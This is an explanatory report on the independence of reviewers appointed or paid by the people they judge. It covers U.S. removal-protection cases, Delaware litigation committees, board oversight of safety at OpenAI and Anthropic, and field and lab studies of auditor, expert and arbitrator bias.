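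In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners' statutory protection against dismissal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who cannot be responsible for how subordinates use it unless he can dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in its own hearings and sues companies in court, and Roberts classed all of these as executive functions. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same protection because it considered the FTC's work mostly legislative and judicial.

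Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the older decision when it created agencies insulated from the president. Roberts answered that such agencies are still subject to politics because they tend to depend more on Congress. He also thought that voters should know whom to blame when an agency uses its power badly. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing by Congress's research staff, summarises Justice Sotomayor's dissent for the other three justices. She pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

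The majority's case is stronger for officials who set policy than for officials who judge. Voters can reasonably hold a president responsible for which kinds of fraud the FTC pursues first. But a company accused of fraud needs the commissioners to decide its case on the evidence, whatever the president's priorities. Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but warned that a business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a new rule, an in-house hearing or a prosecution from other agencies that the president now also controls.

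By contrast, a commissioner who wants to investigate a firm close to the president can lose the job without any stated reason, and the other commissioners will know this when they decide whether to continue. After the ruling, outsiders can no longer cite the commissioners' job security as a reason to trust a decision to drop the case, although the ruling does not make the commissioners biased and some would continue regardless.

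Officials who review the executive are affected to different degrees. Inspectors general, who audit federal departments from within, already had weaker protection because the president could remove them after giving Congress notice and reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished investigating and informing Congress from the power to sue, so Congress might be able to protect a watchdog's tenure by denying it any power to act on its findings. The Court also left open the position of judges on specialised courts outside the ordinary federal judiciary, such as the Tax Court.

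It is also uncertain whether prosecutors like Morrison are still protected from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the majority did not directly address inferior officers, and that its reasoning raises the question of whether a president could personally dismiss one appointed by a court.

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the justices instead upheld tenure protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that decision narrow and explains that the administration had not let the governor argue her case before Trump dismissed her.

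Congress could respond by taking powers back from the agencies, although Gorsuch expected a president to veto such a law. The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before an agency may act. Those rules could stop a president from using an agency against his opponents, but they would do little to make it investigate his friends, since he could dismiss enough members to leave it unable to act.

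### The pattern and the case that fits it worst

Most of these cases support the rule that the executive may appoint a reviewer if it follows its own appointment procedure, the appointing official is not also running one side of the case, and nobody in government can end or extend the reviewer's job because of what the reviewer finds. *Weiss* is a partial exception because the military judges had no fixed terms, but other rules separated them from the commander who had brought the charges.

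*Slaughter* is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the others. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's observation that people who hold office at someone's pleasure depend on that person, and treated this dependence as a strength of the constitutional design. In *Starrs*, the Scottish judges had found the same kind of dependence incompatible with a fair trial. Much of the conflict between the two rulings disappears if an FTC commissioner is an assistant to the president and the sheriff in *Starrs* is a judge, since a president is entitled to loyal assistants. But FTC commissioners also decide cases against particular companies, and the majority in *Slaughter* counted that work as executive power. It did not consider whether a company in such a case could object, under *Tumey*, that the president can dismiss the commissioners hearing it.

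## Directors who review the people who put them on the board

Company directors often owe their seats to people they may later have to judge. Stockholders elect the board, but usually from candidates whom the existing directors or a dominant stockholder picked. When a stockholder accuses those people of harming the company, the right to sue belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue.

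### Special litigation committees

A stockholder can bring such a claim on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, the stockholder must first ask the board to sue, unless at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. In that case the suit can go ahead without the board's consent.

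The company then has one more chance to take back control. Its board can appoint a special litigation committee of one or more directors who had no part in the events and give it sole authority over the claim. The committee investigates and decides whether the company should pursue the claim, settle it or ask the court to end it. In *Kaplan v. Wyatt*, an opinion quoted by the law firm Simpson Thacher, a Delaware Court of Chancery judge called this committee a "new creature" and wrote that the procedure "takes the case away from the plaintiff".

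The Delaware Supreme Court had approved the use of special litigation committees in *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981). A stockholder accused Zapata's directors of bringing forward the exercise date of their stock options to save themselves income tax, which cost the company a tax deduction. The remaining directors later appointed two new directors as a committee, which recommended ending the litigation. The court recognised that the new directors were judging the people who had appointed them, and worried that they might think "there but for the grace of God go I" about their fellow directors.

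It therefore created a two-step test, which Chief Justice Seitz (2022), in *Diep v. Trimaran Pollo Partners, L.L.C*, restated:

1. The company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith, investigated reasonably and had reasonable bases for its conclusions. If there is a real factual dispute about any of these, the court must let the suit continue.
2. If the committee passes, the judge may still decide, using his or her own business judgment, whether dismissal is in the company's interests.

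Courts normally presume that directors are independent and leave the challenger to prove otherwise, much as the Court in *Withrow* presumed that a medical board was honest. Under *Zapata*, the committee bears the burden of proving its own independence, so it loses if the evidence is unclear. *Zapata*'s optional second step lets the judge stop a dismissal that meets the formal requirements but still looks wrong.

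### Two Stanford professors investigate Oracle

In January 2001 four directors of the software company Oracle sold shares at $30 or more a share. Larry Ellison, the chief executive, raised over $894 million. The finance chief, Jeffrey Henley, raised about $32 million, and two outside directors, Donald Lucas and Michael Boskin, raised about $5 million each. On 1 March Oracle announced that it would miss its earnings forecast, and the shares fell 21% in a day to $16.88. Stockholders accused the four of trading on inside information.

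Judge Leo Strine (2003), in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, had to decide whether Oracle's committee could end the suit. The committee's two members, both Stanford professors, were Joseph Grundfest, who taught law and had been a securities regulator, and Hector Garcia-Molina, a computer scientist. They had joined the board in October 2001, after the disputed sales. Lucas had led the effort to recruit them, with Boskin's help.

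Neither man had money at stake in the outcome. Oracle paid them $250 an hour for the committee's work, less than they could earn as consultants, and they offered to give up the fee if the court thought it compromised them. They had tenure, so Stanford could not dismiss them for recommending a lawsuit, and there was no evidence that either had to raise funds for the university. The prospect of future work therefore gave them almost no incentive to favour the defendants.

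The committee's lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and its report ran to 1,110 pages. The committee concluded that even an executive with all of Oracle's internal figures would not have known in January that the company would miss its forecast. Ellison had sold only 2% of his shares, which made it less plausible that he was scheming to escape a falling price.

The committee's report mentioned only a few links to Stanford. Boskin was a professor there, and Lucas had made some donations, including $50,000 in shares to the law school after Grundfest gave a speech at his request. About half of that went to Grundfest's research. The stockholders obtained documents and testimony that revealed much more:

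- Boskin had taught Grundfest in the 1970s, and both were senior fellows and steering committee members of the same Stanford economic policy institute.
- Lucas chaired that institute's advisory board, and its conference centre bore his name. He had given Stanford $4.1 million of his own money, and a family foundation that he chaired had given $11.7 million.
- Ellison's medical foundation had paid or promised Stanford nearly $10 million. While Oracle was recruiting the professors, he was publicly considering a large academic programme at Stanford or Harvard. Stanford's proposal had a budget of $170 million.

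The committee argued that directors lack independence only if an accused person dominates and controls them. Strine accepted that nobody controlled these two, but he rejected the test. He imagined two brothers on a board, both rich and strong-willed, and asked whether any sensible person would let one investigate the other. People act out of friendship, loyalty and concern for their standing as well as greed, so a court has to consider those motives too.

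Strine then asked what would be on the mind of a professor in Grundfest's position. Recommending a suit meant accusing a former teacher and a major donor of something close to a crime, and clearing them risked looking like favouritism. Strine let the suit continue because considerations other than Oracle's interests could have influenced Grundfest, so the committee had not proved its independence. He did not conclude that Grundfest would be lenient, and thought Grundfest might even have been tougher on Boskin.

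The committee also said that Lucas's gifts were tiny compared with Stanford's endowment, and Strine replied that endowments grow one gift at a time. It said that the professors had not known about many of the ties, but Strine thought they should have looked, and he found it hard to believe that Grundfest had missed the name on the conference centre. Ellison disclosed that Stanford had refused to admit his child, to show that the university did not feel beholden to him. Strine thought the refusal might equally have made Stanford more anxious not to offend him again.

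The weakest part of the decision is its evidence about human behaviour. Strine admitted that neither side had cited any social science on how people act within institutions, so he relied on common experience, and tenured academics criticise their universities fairly often. But the burden of proof makes his conclusion easier to accept, because he only had to find that a reasonable doubt remained. Oracle could also have avoided the problem easily. The committee pointed out that Stanford had 1,700 professors, and Strine noted that many more on the west coast didn't have these connections.

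The committee was probably right about the trading. Strine later ruled for the defendants on the merits, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his ruling in 2005. As with the reheard *Caperton* appeal, a defensible result did not make the original reviewers suitable.

### Friendship, and a career owed to a family

The next year, in *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court was more tolerant of friendships between directors and the people they review. A stockholder in Martha Stewart's media company wanted to sue Stewart, claiming that her sale of shares in a drug company had harmed the media company. The stockholder argued that she did not need to ask the board first because several directors were Stewart's friends. One of them, Darla Moore, had attended the same wedding party as Stewart, and a magazine had described the two women's friendship.

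The court held that friendship or an outside business relationship is not enough by itself to show that a director lacks independence. The facts must suggest that the director would rather risk her reputation than the relationship. Stewart also held about 94% of the votes and could replace any director, but the court said this was not enough without further facts.

Procedure explains much of the difference between *Beam* and *Oracle*. The stockholder in *Beam* had to allege specific facts before she could obtain evidence through the lawsuit, and the court presumed that the directors were independent. It criticised her for not asking to inspect the company's records before suing. If the same directors had formed a litigation committee, they would have had to prove their independence. A friendship about which a court knows very little can therefore disqualify a director who serves on a litigation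 committee but not one whose independence is presumed.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) provides examples of such further facts. Blue Bell, a family-run ice cream company in Texas, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A stockholder wanted to sue its managers, including the chief executive, Paul Kruse. W. J. Rankin, Blue Bell's recently retired finance chief, was one of the directors who would have considered the request. He had started as an assistant to Kruse's father and worked at the company for 28 years. The Kruse family had also led a fundraising effort that got a building at a local college named after him.

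A lower court thought Rankin independent, partly because he had once voted to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive, both of which Kruse held. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, in an opinion by Strine, by then its chief justice. A director might oppose a friend on company structure and still be unable to support suing him. Although Rankin had retired, he owed his career to the family, and like the elected judge in West Virginia, he could be influenced by gratitude without expecting any further benefit.

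Three years later, *Diep* tested how far these ideas apply to committee members recruited by the accused. An investment firm had sold about $118 million of shares in El Pollo Loco, a restaurant chain, before bad news about the chain's sales. Dean Kehler, one of the firm's founders, had recruited two of the three committee members to the board. He told one of them, William Floyd, that nobody had done anything illegal or unethical, although the share sale looked bad. The other, Carol Lynton, had dined with Kehler and his wife about 20 times since the 1980s.

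The Delaware Supreme Court still held that the committee had proved its independence. Seitz noted that the members had disclosed these ties at the start, whereas Oracle's committee had left many out. The members in this case were experienced business people with reputations to protect, they had hired independent lawyers, and the stockholder did not challenge the third member. One justice dissented.

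The decision is hard to reconcile with *Oracle*, although none of Kehler's ties were as strong as Grundfest's. Disclosing a tie makes it easier to examine but doesn't weaken it. The court's reliance on reputation is also questionable. A director who wants seats on other boards may value a reputation for careful judgment, but the people who offer those seats are often executives and investors like Kehler, who may prefer directors who do not sue them.

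Dallum (2009) observes that courts rarely deny a committee's motion to dismiss. Committees also seldom let a suit continue. The blog Delaware Litigation called it unusual when, in 2019, another Oracle committee let a suit about an acquisition go ahead. These patterns fit a bias towards dismissal, but they would also appear if most of the suits were weak.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature made it harder to challenge directors' independence in disputes over conflicted transactions, such as a company buying a business from its controlling stockholder. The amendments, known as SB 21, create safe harbours. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026), a controlling stockholder can avoid damages if either an informed committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested minority stockholders approve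 the deal. A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals.

The amendments also require courts to presume that a director of a listed company is disinterested if the director is not a party to the transaction and the board finds that the director meets the stock exchange's independence rules. If a controlling stockholder is involved, the board must also apply the exchange's criteria to the director's ties with that stockholder. A challenger can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest or relationship. Under the law, nomination by an interested person is not, by itself, evidence against a director.

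Stockholders of the energy company Clearway challenged the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. They argued that the safe harbours took away the Court of Chancery's constitutional power to remedy disloyalty, and that the legislature could not cancel existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026, as Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports. The decision was unanimous, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144 of the* (2026). It settles that the legislature had the power to pass the law, but not whether the presumption identifies independent directors well.

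Supporters say companies need to know whose approval will count before they agree to a deal. Klehr Harrison describes the law as an effort to restore predictability after *In re Match Group*, a 2024 decision that exposed more deals with controlling stockholders to close judicial review. Some people also feared that companies would move to other states, which Bell, Kristy and colleagues call "DExit" in *Open for Business*. These law firms advise companies and directors, so their support for the law is unsurprising, but the complaint about uncertainty has substance. Strine himself conceded that judging each director in context leaves some indeterminacy.

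Neff, Gerber and colleagues note in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* that opponents called the law unconstitutional and contrary to Delaware's legal tradition. A more practical objection is that the exchange definitions of independence mostly cover jobs, payments and family ties. In *Oracle*, Strine described such definitions as blanket labels that ignore the particular decision a director faces. The two Stanford professors would probably have met those definitions. Their opponents would then have needed detailed facts to rebut the presumption, but they obtained the most damaging ones only after gaining access to documents and witnesses.

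The rule on nominations is easier to defend. A controlling stockholder can choose every director, so a court that treated nomination as proof of bias could never find an independent director at such a company. But the stockholder also decides who stays on the board, and a director who depends on the fees has a reason to please it. The words "by itself" should allow a court to consider that dependence alongside other facts. The amendments deal with transactions, so a committee that wants to end a lawsuit probably still has to prove its independence under *Zapata*.

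### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The boards of AI developers also review the work of executives who helped choose their directors. But when a board committee decides that a model is safe enough to release, no judge ordinarily examines the decision, and the committee does not have to prove its independence to anyone.

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The company's announcement named four directors as members: Bret Taylor, the board's chairman; Adam D'Angelo; Nicole Seligman; and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees responsible for research, safety and security also sat on it. Altman was therefore helping to review safety practices he was responsible for, and the employees were reviewing their own work with their boss on the committee.

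That September, after a 90-day review, OpenAI turned it into a committee of outside directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board a month earlier, became the committee's chairman. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency who had joined the committee in June. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. OpenAI said that the committee and the full board could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

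In October 2025, part of this arrangement became a commitment to public officials. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, was converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the plan on certain conditions. Delaware's statement of no objection and California's memorandum of understanding include these undertakings:

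- The committee remains part of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and oversees safety and security across the group.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chairman sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings and receive the same information as its directors.
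- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chairman, must have no seat on the company's board.

These terms are stronger than a policy that OpenAI could change by itself, and they give the committee a power that most outside reviewers lack. They do less to address how the committee's members are chosen. The foundation appoints the company's directors, but when the conversion took effect the two boards had almost the same members, including Altman. Kolter was the only member of the foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's. The other three members of his committee were, as directors, also responsible for the company whose products they might have to stop.

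D'Angelo's case shows how hard such judgments can be. He voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which is better evidence of independence than most directors can offer. But he also runs Quora, whose Poe service sells access to OpenAI's models. After *Marchand*, a Delaware court would be unlikely to treat one vote against Altman as conclusive, and would want to know how much Quora depends on OpenAI.

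Outsiders have little other information to judge by. Kolter told the Associated Press soon after the conversion that his committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for an independent board committee at each developer that signed it.

### The review of Altman's dismissal

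When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back as chief executive under a new board. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, stayed. The two new members, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, chaired a special committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

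On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary of the review. According to the summary, WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat the same day. OpenAI did not publish a full report or the underlying evidence.

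Taylor and Summers had no part in Altman's dismissal, which counts in their favour. But they had joined the board under the deal that brought him back, and a finding against him would have reopened a crisis in which the company had nearly lost most of its staff. A committee in that position would struggle to meet the burden in *Zapata*, however honest its members were.

The secrecy matters more because Helen Toner, a member of the dismissed board, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account is in tension with the summary, though both can be accurate, since a board may lose trust in someone for misleading it about safety without believing that a product is dangerous. A reader cannot tell how WilmerHale dealt with her evidence. In *Oracle*, by contrast, the stockholders could question the committee's members,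 and so discovered the ties that its report had left out.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to move the choice of directors outside the company. In September 2023 it described a trust whose members hold no shares in Anthropic and can elect and remove some of its directors. Over time, the trust was to elect a majority of the board. Stockholders choose the remaining directors.

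Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. A one-year term looked dangerous in *Starrs* because a government minister controlled renewal, but Anthropic's managers have no such control over the trustees. Still, a group that picks its own members can keep the outlook of the people who first chose it.

The trust was slow to appoint directors at first. It appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, in May 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined the trust itself in June 2025. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority.

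This gives the board's majority a source of appointment that Anthropic's executives do not control. Neither the Oracle committee nor OpenAI's has had such a source. The trustees still depend on the company for much of what they know about it, although Anthropic must notify them of some major decisions. Stockholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees, and the required share rises as the trust gains seats. Anthropic's announcement gave no percentages, so readers could not judge from it how easily stockholders might use that power.

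## What studies show about reviewers chosen or paid by one side

The judges in the Oracle and San Bernardino cases had little evidence for their assumptions about how reviewers and their clients behave. Economists and psychologists have tested similar assumptions in studies of working auditors, arbitrators and forensic experts.

A client can get a favourable review in three ways. It can pick a reviewer who already leans its way, a reviewer who starts with an open mind can drift towards the client's view without noticing, or a reviewer can see a problem and leave it out of the report to keep the work. The difference matters because the threat of a fine may stop a reviewer who is lying but has much less effect on one who believes the report.

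Researchers need suitable study designs to separate these explanations. If they assign reviewers to clients at random, the client cannot have picked sympathetic ones. If they pay reviewers to be accurate in a judgment the client will never see, and a reviewer's judgment still favors the client, the reviewer probably believes that judgment.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best field evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to file a yearly report from a certified private auditor they choose and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state regulator to change that arrangement for some plants in 2009 and 2010.

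They took 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, got a new system, and the rest carried on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit cost.
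- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely the readings matched the colleges' own.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same surprise visits to plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare what both groups of auditors reported with the pollution the plants actually released.

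Under the old system, many of the audits were largely false. For soot and dust from boilers, the plants' own auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the share of readings reported as legal was 29 percentage points higher for auditors under the old system than for the colleges. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

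The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which could expect the harshest penalties if the regulator learned their true emissions. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

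Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system, so the reform did more than replace dishonest firms with honest ones. But some firms had several teams, so they could have sent different people to the two groups of plants.

Much of the misreporting was probably deliberate. An auditor who charges less than it costs to take the samples has probably skipped some and knowingly made up the readings.

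The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant, because every plant in the new system was subject to all of the changes. The accuracy bonus may have contributed, since reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that season could explain the rise.

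Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. An assigned auditor on a very low fee would still skip the samples, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked could keep the extra money. An auditor who faced checks but needed the plant's next contract would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The experiment lasted two years, and they warn that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors.

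### Finding a reviewer who already agrees

The researchers in Gujarat could prevent plants from choosing sympathetic auditors, but most clients are free to look for them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that prosecutors and defence lawyers seek out psychologists and psychiatrists whom they expect to support their side. If prosecution experts tend to rate offenders as more dangerous than defence experts do, the difference may only reflect which experts the lawyers chose. Van den Berg's count of arbitrators' dissents may have the same explanation.

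Experts' views can also affect which side they are willing to work for. The psychologist Tess Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases for *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* Those who opposed the death penalty more strongly were more willing to work for the defence. A defence lawyer who hired the first expert to accept would therefore tend to get an opponent of the death penalty, even without looking for one. The survey did not measure whether the experts' views changed their findings.

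Companies can search for a lenient auditor too, but it is hard to tell whether they succeed. Clive Lennox pointed out in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000) that the new auditor's opinion should be compared with the one the old auditor would have given. For example, a failing company with a 60% chance of a bad opinion from a new auditor is better off switching if its chance with the old one would have been 80%. Earlier research had not made this comparison. It had found that companies often changed auditors after a bad opinion and then got another, which suggested that switching did not help.

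Lennox used data on British companies to build a statistical model of the opinions auditors give. He then estimated the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to switch auditors. He found that companies would have received bad opinions more often, which suggests that they were successfully choosing the more lenient option. This result depends on the model, since nobody can observe the opinion that a dismissed auditor would have given. It also doesn't show whether an auditor was always lenient or became lenient to win the client.

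### Drifting towards the client

To find out whether a client changes a reviewer's judgment, researchers have to prevent the client from choosing the reviewer. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) did this by paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders and deceiving them about who their client was. Some were led to believe they were working for the prosecution, and others for the defence. Big Think reported that all of them scored the same four case files.

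Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. At that difference, if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. The researchers concluded that some, but not all, of the experts showed allegiance. They compared the two sides only with each other, so their results do not show whether one side's experts moved further from a neutral assessment than the other's.

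The effect was clearer on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires a lot of judgment, than on a more standardised scale. This fits the courts' worry about close cases, because a reviewer can more easily favour a client when the evidence or scoring rules leave room for judgment.

The experts do not seem to have noticed their own bias. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers later sent participants the scores so they could compare themselves with others, but the participants still did not accept that they were biased. A later review, *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, reports that forensic evaluators generally see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves. However, some participants may have hoped for more work from the side they believed had hired them, so the experiment does not completely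 rule out deliberate leniency.

Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe similar patterns in Canadian research on the same psychopathy checklist. They also review two sets of experiments on judging whether a witness is credible. Sauerland and colleagues produced allegiance by giving participants a letter from the side that had supposedly hired them, but Arbiyah and colleagues later tried this and did not find the effect.

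Otzipka and Volbert ran an experiment with 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Each read about a case of alleged child sexual abuse, supposedly on behalf of the defence, the court or the accessory prosecution, which represents the alleged victim. The three groups rated the allegation as about equally credible, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the accessory prosecution did. Half the participants used a structured method from intelligence analysis that requires testing each piece of evidence against every explanation, but it made no significant difference.

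This result is weaker evidence against allegiance than it might appear. More than half of the participants were still students, and they received only a voucher worth €5 or €7. The sample was also smaller than planned, so the study could have missed a small effect. The finding about emphasis is also worrying, because a judge relies on the evidence a report selects as well as on its conclusion. Checking the conclusions alone would not have revealed this problem.

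Arbitrators who knew which party had appointed them also tended to favour it in an experiment by Puig and Strezhnev (2017), *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*. The researchers gave arbitration professionals around the world a short hypothetical case. Puig explained in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (2016) that some participants were told a particular party had appointed them, while others received a "blind" appointment, in which they did not know who had chosen them. Because the researchers assigned these versions at random, differences in the arbitrators' existing views cannot explain the result.

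The arbitrators were answering a survey, with no fee at stake and no colleagues to persuade, so the effect could be larger or smaller in real cases. Hiding the appointer's identity from the arbitrators should reduce this kind of bias, but a party could still pick someone whose published views suit its case.

Professional auditors also judge a company's accounts slightly more favorably when told that they work for the company. In the first of three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of the four largest American firms. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering an investment in it. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%, a difference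 of less than half an approval per person over the five problems.

The difference is modest, but it came from a small change in the materials, which differed only in who had supposedly hired the auditors. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. They had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had closed after a criminal conviction. However, the experiment had no neutral group, because an auditor working for an investor may be too strict. When the auditors gave their own view of the right accounting, those working for the company were again more favourable to it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

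In the second experiment, 112 people recruited around two universities negotiated the sale of a fictional company, half as buyers and sellers and half as their agents. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents still put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Because the bonus rewarded accuracy, most of the agents probably believed their estimates.

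The agents also had little idea how far off their estimates were. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were on average $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third experiment, where every agent received the same flat fee, 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right.

In the second experiment, the way agents were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. Some received a fixed fee, some received a share of the result, and some could earn up to $10 in future business if their client was pleased. The groups averaged fewer than 20 agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Unlike auditors, who are not supposed to argue for their clients, these agents had done so before trying to be neutral. The results therefore apply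 best to a reviewer who advises a client first and assesses it later.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a gradual process they call "moral seduction". If so, a reviewer's sincere statement of impartiality is weak evidence that the reviewer is impartial. English courts already treat such statements from judges this way.

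### Being lenient to keep the work

Money clearly affected the auditors in Gujarat, but that experiment changed several things at once. Credit ratings offer a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) both grade the risk that a company will fail to repay its bonds, and they used to charge the investors who read the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974.

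*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or carried more risk, as one would expect if S&P valued the issuers' business.

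The study shows that ratings rose after the change in payment, but not that they became less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before. It also relies on one agency's switch in the middle of an unsettled decade for bond markets. Later work by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, is consistent with the study's finding. They compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

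Many global brands require their suppliers' factories to pass inspections of working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 inspections that one auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Inspectors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 per visit compared with 6.5. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before reported 4% fewer violations than other teams.

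The researchers compared each factory with itself over time, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain these results. They also allowed for factories tending to improve from one inspection to the next. But who paid was not random, and without a second measurement like the one in Gujarat, the researchers could not check the number of violations inspectors reported against the actual number.

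The 8% difference is small compared with the amount of false reporting in Gujarat. The two studies measured different things, but the gap may also be partly because the brands nearly always decided which factories to inspect and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually could not choose a more lenient inspector. If so, payment does much more harm when the party paying can also choose the reviewer.

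The effect of returning inspectors is harder to classify. They may have grown friendly with the managers, or they may have kept looking for the problems they found last time and missed new ones. The second explanation involves no favouritism, but the brand would get a less complete report either way.

Not every study finds that payment influences reviewers. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined American companies in financial trouble. Auditors who earned more from selling these companies consulting and other services were no less likely to warn that the company might fail. The researchers suggested that the fear of lawsuits and of a damaged reputation outweighed the extra fees.

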